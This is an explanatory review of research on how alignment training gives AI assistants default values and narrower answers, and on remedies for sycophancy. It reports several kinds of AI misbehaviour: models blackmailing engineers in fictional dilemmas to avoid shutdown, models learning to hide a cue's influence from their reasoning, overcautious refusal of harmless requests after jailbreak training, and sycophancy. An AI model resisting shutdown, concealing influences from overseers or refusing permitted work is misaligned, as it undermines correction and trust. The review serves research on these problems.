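Alignment training gives assistants default values and usually makes their answers to the same question more alike. Users can't see either effect in a single conversation, because they can't tell that the assistant takes the same side of a dispute or tells the same joke with everyone else. Some of the default values come from the people and models that judge the responses, and others come from the reward model, which already has biases before it is trained on any comparisons.

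### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues looked for preferences that reward models keep from the language models they are built on. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so that they would not miss an unexpected favourite. In an earlier study using this method, called exhaustive token search, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

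The 2026 paper tested ten leading open reward models with 54 versions of the prompt, half of them about the worst thing ever. It used word lists from psychology to sort the answers into agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the prompts about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just scoring certain words highly whatever the question.

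On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words for both groups of models, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models give these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also borrowed DPO's way of reading a reward off the ratio of two models' probabilities. This works for any two models, so one can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

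score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave a word 5% and Llama gave it 60%, the score would be 0.81. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger ratio but a score of only about 0.000003. Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

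Training on preference data slowly reduces the difference between reward models built on different base models. The researchers trained reward models from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training, and some of it remained. In other runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data led to a smaller gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset most of it. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's method deliberately preserved the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

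These experiments used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might remove the difference faster. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how an assistant would advise somebody on a career or a marriage. It is reasonable to infer from the top-ranked words that the difference reaches finished assistants, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Which way do current models lean?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with public opinion surveys. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, cite its finding that the answers match the profile of people over-represented in web text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite its finding that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. Fulay and colleagues (2024) reported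 that reward models trained for truthfulness leaned politically left. Christian and colleagues point out that this study left the cause open.

Most recent tests still find a left lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this was not statistically different from zero. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models also gave answers in that quarter but described themselves as centrist, so asking a model about its politics is a poor substitute for testing it.

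A model's political lean can change direction with the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal shares of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarise, so an even-handed summary would draw about a third of its content from each. Right-leaning content made up 62.5% and 65.6% of the output of two Gemma 3 models, and roughly half or slightly more for Llama 3 models. Smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured left-leaning content, which made up 44% to 54% of their output. Centrist content was underrepresented in every model's output, at 4% to 22%. The Gemma 3 family can therefore look left-wing on a questionnaire and right-wing in a news summary. A questionnaire measures which statements a model endorses, while a summary measures which material it selects, so there is no strong reason to expect the same lean in both.

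### Where does the lean come from?

*The Hidden Bias* attributes models' political lean to their pretraining text. Models with different designs lean the same way, which makes sense if they all learned from similar text. But their developers may also use similar instruction data and raters, so the resemblance doesn't establish that pretraining is the cause. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites evidence for both explanations. Faulborn and colleagues found that base models were often relatively neutral, while instruction-tuned models were further left on economic and cultural questions. Ceron and colleagues found political orientations already present in pretraining data.

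The counts in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) suggest how both could be right. They cover samples of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

| Training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Instruction tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
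| Preference training (DPO) | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Political text is rarer in the later stages of training but much more one-sided. A base model trained on text from both sides can continue a text from either, and instruction tuning could then teach it which side an assistant usually takes. The counts can't prove this, because nearly all the later documents are neutral and the preference figures don't separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

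*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study by Westfield and colleagues in which users saw a leftward slant in many models' answers on American topics but preferred more neutral answers. If the people who supply preference data feel the same way, their choices should reduce the slant. Fulay and colleagues' result also raises the possibility that rewarding accuracy shifts the score on questions where the evidence favours one side's position. That would explain part of a lean on factual disputes, but would hardly explain one on questions of pure value.

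Geopolitical opinions are the clearest case of post-training shaping a model's values. Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers. In each scenario two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a second question, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should switch its answer between the two questions, so an unchanged answer suggests a bias towards an option label such as A. The researchers kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most models switched, and they varied the order of the countries and which one was the aggressor.

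Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version was close to neutral about China, although the researchers describe its pretraining data as mainly Chinese. Its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and it was the only one of the seven models to end up clearly pro-China. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Six of the seven models shifting in the expected direction could still be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also counted the size of each shift gave p = 0.032.

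The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Post-training also consists largely of data, and the shift could come from raters, instruction examples or deliberate policy. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that a forced choice between A and B does not reveal. One of their seven base models, GLM 4, was not neutral at all, possibly because its developer had already mixed in instruction data.

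Post-training may also change what a model says openly more than how it treats people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites work in which additional preference training reduced explicit social bias but not implicit bias. In another study it cites, models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when the text was in African American English, particularly after training on human feedback. A test that names the group could therefore miss much of the bias.

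### How a 60–40 split becomes 93–7

Training can favour one view far more strongly than the raters do, even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a question of opinion and 40% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a reward advantage of log(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of A by e^0.41, which is 1.5. If the starting model already gives A 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and training makes them 13.5 to 1. Written with shares,

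new share of A = (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 93%

A view held by 40% of the raters now appears in 7% of the answers. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where the minority view almost disappears. They attribute it to the drift penalty, which carries the starting model's bias into the result. Stronger optimisation weakens that influence but amplifies the majority view among raters.

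| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 46% | 87% |

(Share of answer A after training when 60% of raters prefer it.)

The trained model matches the raters in only one cell, where the starting model is evenly split and β is 1. In the bottom row, the answer most raters prefer remains less common than the other until β passes about 5.4.

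Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses and found that the starting model nearly always gave one response almost all of the pair's probability. This result makes the problem look worse than it is. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long response is far less likely than a short one regardless of its content, and the researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. The example above avoids this difficulty if A and B each stand for all the responses that express one view.

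### Why familiar answers win

The calculation assumed that raters judge the content of an answer. They may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people tend to like text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the response under the base model)

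A positive α means that, of two equally good responses, the more predictable one scores higher. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in the HelpSteer dataset that raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable response in a pair tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured predictability. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and some of the predictable ones may just have been clearer.

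Under the exact solution for RLHF with this reward, responses of equal quality get new probabilities proportional to their old ones raised to the power 1 + αβ. If the starting model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the shares become 59%, 27% and 14% with α = 0.57 and β = 1, and 97%, 3% and 0.2% with β = 10. These numbers only illustrate the direction, because the estimate of α used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole response. The calculation has the same form as the loop in which a model rewards its own most likely answers, but here the reward for likely answers comes from human taste.

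An AI rater could also favour predictable text, especially if it has had the same training as the model it rates. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small models as writers and judges of short stories. Tuning made their stories 7% to 9% more predictable per token in one family and about 24% in the other. As judges, the tuned models barely moved towards predictable stories compared with their base versions. Every estimated shift was below one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Length and display order influenced the tuned judges more than the base versions.

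### How much range do models lose?

One widely quoted measurement has the number of plausible next steps falling from 12 to 1.2. It comes from Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, who define

branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

A model that always chose among 12 equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 12, and one whose next token was always certain would have a factor of 1. The fall from 12 to 1.2 is an extreme case from the beginning of a response. Over whole responses, tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models had factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. When the researchers started a base model's response with a phrase typical of assistants, such as "Sure", its branching factor also fell quickly. Part of the fall in tuned models therefore comes from opening responses with such phrases, which lead into predictable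 text that the base model could already write.

Counting tokens can also overstate diversity, because a model can say the same thing in many different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. On story prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, but its diversity of meaning was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the base model.

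They followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model through the same three kinds of training.

| Olmo 3 version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

(Change in the diversity of meaning as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.)

The stages reduced diversity by different amounts in the two versions, so the training method alone can't explain the loss. The Think version learned from the answers of only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity in the first stage, leaving little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version had more varied instruction data, but it also started from the tuned Think model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Versions that skipped both stages and trained only on verifiable rewards kept 93% of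 the base model's diversity.

Other studies disagree about which training stage narrows answers most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found nearly the opposite when they asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9. With the base versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the distribution of answers varied greatly with the wording of the request. After instruction tuning, all 100 wordings gave almost the same distribution, which was close to one the base model had already produced for some wording. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly made the likeliest answers even more likely. These findings would be easier to reconcile if a stage's effect depends more on the breadth of its data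 than on the training method.

Post-training data can give a model very specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's fondness for lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Larger models may pick up such habits more thoroughly. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but that this pattern reversed among tuned models. In the researchers' own training runs, variety also fell as the number of instruction examples rose. They argue that a larger model fits the narrow data more closely.

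On this account, broad data should have the opposite effect, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that it does. They divided the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two people's answers match. In the example above, two people from a group split 60–40 match 52% of the time, and two answers from a model split 93–7 match 87% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.7. Three of the four assistants they tested on survey questions started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised training on enough real survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, but ordinary instruction data rarely contain a representative sample of what people would say.

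Changing the prompt can also recover some of the lost range. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in tests. The probabilities may not be the important part, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) got similar results by simply asking for all the answers.

### When is a narrower range better?

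When a question has one right answer, developers usually want training to narrow the model's answers. If the 60% of raters in the earlier example are right, a model that gives their answer 93% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But if those raters share a misconception, the model will be wrong at least 93% of the time.

A model's answers also become less diverse when it stops giving bad ones. To separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers only. For a set of basic programming problems, only 38% of the fall in diversity remained when they did this, so most of the loss came from removing errors. For exact instructions, 83% remained, which means that the models had mostly stopped producing acceptable alternatives. Stories are harder to assess, because an LLM judge preferred the tuned models'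 stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the variety of meaning had fallen by 63%.

The Think model lost 79% of its diversity on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 78% on PRISM, which covers contested values. The loss on TruthfulQA is welcome if the model converges on the truth, but the similar loss on PRISM may hide disagreement among reasonable people.

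Even there, variety between responses is an imperfect measure. It would give a high score to a model that argues for a tax cut to half its users and against it to the other half, though each user hears only one side, and a low score to a model that gives everyone the same fair account of both sides. A user with a minority view needs an assistant that can represent that view when it matters.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages this ability. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With instruction tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family when training had covered neither topic. A one-sided default isn't necessarily a fault.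 For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This ability declined further with more training and, under RLHF and DPO, with a larger β. The decline appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple choice, so some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected from a list. The experiment deliberately used one-sided training data, whereas commercial assistants learn from a mixture of aims, so the results show that a risk exists but not how large it usually is.

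In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the view it had been asked to take. Refusals accounted for only a small share. Further training on just this identification task restored much of the models' ability to follow either side, while their defaults stayed mostly the same.

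## What reduces these biases, and what do the remedies cost?

Developers can try to remove a judgement bias from the preference data, the reward model, the optimisation or the finished model's behaviour. Acting early can address the cause, but only if the bias comes from the stage being changed. For example, much of the sycophancy in open models appears during instruction tuning, and better preference data can't prevent that. Remedies for sycophancy can also go too far and make a model contradict users who are right.

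### Changing the raters and their instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to look for. The crowd-workers who accepted persuasive falsehoods could not look anything up, so giving raters a search engine and telling them to check the user's claim first should prevent some of these mistakes. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment also suggests, but does not prove, that instructions matter.

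Instructions to raters can introduce new biases. When Anthropic told raters to choose the more harmless response, they rewarded evasive ones. Warning raters against agreement might likewise lead them to mark down responses that agree with a user who is right.

A broader pool of raters helps when a mistake is specific to one group. If strain in one workforce raises the preference for a validating response from 50% to 53%, taking half of the labels from unstrained raters elsewhere reduces the shift to 1.5 points. A broader pool doesn't help with a misconception that most people share. It also doesn't protect minority views by itself, because training on a single reward can still turn a 60–40 split among raters into a much more one-sided set of answers.

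### Giving less weight to biased choices

Another approach is to keep the raters but trust some of their choices less. In the Linda problem, a well-known test of reasoning about probability, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to reward the error.

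Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here b is the rater's assumed rationality. (The paper calls it β, a different quantity from optimisation pressure.) At b = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and a larger b means that it follows the rewards more closely. Standard training uses b = 1 for every choice. The new method sets it separately for each one:

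b = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an LLM judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ and the steepness k determine how quickly trust falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets b = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets b = 0.05. D depends on the response the rater chose as well as the question, so a correct answer to the Linda problem still counts almost fully.

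Lowering b equally for all choices would achieve little, because the reward model could fit the same choices by scaling up its scores. To change which response gets the higher reward, b has to differ between choices. Suppose three raters in four choose the biased response. When the two rewards are equal, each choice pushes the gap between them toward the chosen response, in proportion to its b. The sound response therefore ends up with the higher reward only if b is more than three times as large for the sound choices as for the biased ones.

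To test the method, Horter and colleagues turned the cognitive-bias benchmark by Malberg and colleagues into pairs of answers, one sound and one biased. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer in a fixed share of cases, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained Mistral 7B against it with GRPO. Before this training, Mistral 7B gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices per sound choice | Sound answers, fixed b = 1 | Sound answers, adjusted b |
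|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The score on TruthfulQA hardly changed, and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

In the first row of the table, the raters' choices are split equally between biased and sound answers, so their labels contain no information about which is better. Yet the trained model gave the sound answer 82.7% of the time. The information must have come from the judge and the small set of labelled examples used to tune the method, so in this experiment the method worked largely as AI feedback about cognitive biases. The results for individual biases are consistent with this. Compared with fixed b, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four on which its accuracy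 was below 55%.

Real raters make subtler mistakes than simulated ones, and many of their choices have no agreed right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model decides which stated preferences to discount. The risk is small for the Linda problem but larger for framing effects, where a rater may have a good reason to respond to the wording.

### Retraining the reward model

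To stop reward models from treating cues such as jargon as signs of a good answer, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on modified preference pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the cue and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They left the chosen response unchanged and kept it labelled as the preferred one. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

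Across the five cues, the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between their skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but the averages hide increases for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The method overcorrected for these two cues. The reward models had already favored lists about as often as people did, and flattering responses slightly less often, so there was no excess to remove. Because the cue always appears in the losing response, the method also trains the reward model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. Adding the cue to an equal number of winning responses might avoid this. Developers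 should at least measure people's preference for a cue before training against it.

### When one bias replaces another

These tests scored fixed pairs of responses and did not involve training an assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can't show whether a correction works, because optimisation may exploit another cue once the first no longer raises the reward.

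They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a strong open reward model, and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

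The penalty shortened the responses as intended and did not change accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, so a developer who checked only these two measures would have concluded that it worked. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and lower trivia accuracy. The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues say that training pushed the model towards confidence instead of length, since penalising length discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But a shorter answer also leaves less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself.

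Sycophancy did not change significantly, though it could in other settings. In 14,375 responses to the Reddit disputes, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour responses that side with the poster.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and removes the trend. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within single prompts the correction often overshot or failed. The four strongest of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school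 mathematics, all five favoured longer answers.

A fixed set of test responses can't show whether a correction will work in training. Under the covariance rule, what training amplifies depends on which responses the starting model writes, and a benchmark contains other models' responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical benchmark results, can succeed with one starting model, shift the bias to another cue with a second, and make answers worse with a third. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

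They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, through best-of-N or a short training run, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed reported everything needed to rule out substitution. IFDecorator's trip wires apply the same principle to exact instructions by checking the trained model's own output for shortcuts. Even a full set of measurements covers only the cues someone thought to include.

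### A penalty for agreement

A developer who can't remove the bias from the reward can try to stop optimisation from amplifying it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents this amplification. As shown earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false belief by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among its corrections.

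Now subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response. This multiplies each of their weights by e^(−βλ), so training multiplies the odds of agreement by

(m₁/m₀) × e^(−βλ)

Agreement doesn't increase if this factor is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives λ ≥ (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), and the smallest penalty that satisfies this without being negative is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction, the penalty λ is 0.5. At β = 4, ordinary training would raise a starting agreement rate of 30% to 76%, but the penalty keeps it at 30%. If ordinary training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero and training is unchanged. Of all the trained models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence.

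The penalty prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce it. If instruction tuning has already produced a model that agrees 30% of the time, the rate stays at 30%. The penalty also doesn't stop preference learning from favouring some agreeing responses over others. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the agreeing responses beat a correction 99% of the time, λ is 2.35 at β = 1 and the total stays at 30%, but these highly persuasive responses grow from 10% of the agreeing ones to 94%. Users would see false agreement as often as before, and it would be more convincing.

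Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This prevents agreement from increasing on average, although it could still rise on some prompts.

Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. Suppose a detector can identify agreement but not whether the user is right, so the penalty of 0.5 applies whenever the model agrees. If the model starts out agreeing with 95% of correct users, and the ordinary reward would have left that rate unchanged, then at β = 4 the penalty reduces it to 72%. With nine correct users for every mistaken one, the overall share of wrong verdicts would be 28%, compared with 12% without the penalty. Under optimisation, the model may also learn to endorse claims through framing that the detector misses.

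Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty in a training run. The closest experiment is in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They scaled the deduction so that it typically varied three quarters as much as the reward.

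In the test, a model commented on 300 poems after the user said they liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. The measure of sycophancy was

positivity gap = share of poems where "like" makes the feedback more positive − share where "dislike" does

As N rose to 32 in best-of-N sampling, the gap widened with the ordinary reward and narrowed with the corrected one. So a penalty can counteract selection for sycophancy. However, praising a poem is different from agreeing with a false belief, and Papadatos and Freedman did not test the probe under reinforcement learning, in which a model could adapt to it. They also left for later work the question of whether the penalty reduces performance.

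### Training the model to ignore the cue

The simplest form of consistency training is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model answers a question without a biasing cue, and supervised training then teaches it to give the same response when the cue is present, such as a user saying they prefer a wrong option. Because the model supplies its own target answers, nobody has to label the correct ones. A variant, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its responses.

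*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with DPO, using the response given without the cue as preferred and the response given with it as rejected.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
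| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

(Percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer.)

BCT improved all five models and changed their ordinary MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points. DPO made Gemini more sycophantic, so training on preference pairs chosen to reduce a bias can increase it. Using fresh answers also mattered, since Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5.

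BCT made Gemini overcautious when Irpan and colleagues used it to teach the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

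BCT can also hide a bias. The target response never mentions the user's suggestion, so the model learns not to mention it, which is easier than learning not to be influenced by it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT made both of their models much less likely to mention a cue when it still changed the answer after training. Anyone reading the model's reasoning would be less likely to notice the influence.

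Their alternative compares only how often the model picks the suggested answer. If p is that rate with the cue and q the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the cue receives

reward = −(p − q) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if not. With p = 40% and q = 5%, following the suggestion earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. If the cue instead made the model avoid the suggested answer, so that p was below q, the signs would reverse. The reward therefore discourages needless disagreement as well as sycophancy.

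This method reduced the influence of five types of cue absent from training as much as BCT did in a Llama model, and more than BCT did in GPT OSS 20B. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any of these cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but sampled 256 responses to each.

Consistency training also relies on the model behaving well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, just as a reward model might overgeneralise from users who are usually right.

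Across seven consistency methods, further training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. BCT increased it by 10 points on average and ACT by nearly 19. The increase was 19.8 points for base Llama models and close to zero for instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to their own models' supposedly clean answers, which often contained the sycophancy already. They recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

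### Training on principles

Training on narrow examples often corrects only the behaviour in those examples. Papadatos and Freedman describe earlier work in which Wei and colleagues trained models to answer survey questions about language-processing research regardless of the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on those questions, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

Training on principles is meant to teach reasons that apply more widely. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic addressed a different kind of misbehaviour, in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the behaviour came from pretraining, and ordinary RLHF on chats had not covered models that act through tools.

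Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test that placed them in such dilemmas themselves, a very different situation from advising. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

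Training on reasons may therefore generalise better than training on examples, but it may still change behaviour only in some contexts. A blackmail test is also only indirect evidence about sycophancy, which involves pleasing the user.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Main cost or weakness | Risk of needless disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted rationality | Trained models, simulated raters | Depends on the judge recognising the bias | Low where there is an agreed right answer |
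| Counterfactual retraining | Reward models only | Can shift the bias to another cue | High if the cue always loses |
| Agreement penalty | Proof, and a related best-of-N test | Needs to know when the user is wrong | High if the detector penalises all agreement |
| Consistency training | Five trained models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash | Can hide or entrench a bias | Lower with rate matching |
| Training on principles | Older Claude models in fictional dilemmas | Uncertain transfer to other biases | Depends on the principles |

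(The last column is partly a judgement from how each method works, since few of the experiments measured this risk.)

Consistency training has the best direct evidence for reducing sycophancy, at least in models that already answer well when the user gives no opinion. Rate matching seems to be the better version when developers want to monitor the model's reasoning, though the evidence for it comes from only two models. Neither version can correct a political leaning or general overconfidence that appears however the question is worded, because no wording produces an unbiased answer to copy. For stated confidence on questions with known answers, the squared-error reward is a better choice because it compares the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct.

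The sycophancy tests by Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user proposed would also have done well. A fairer test would also ask the same questions with the user suggesting the right answer, and count both the false claims the model accepts and the true ones it rejects.
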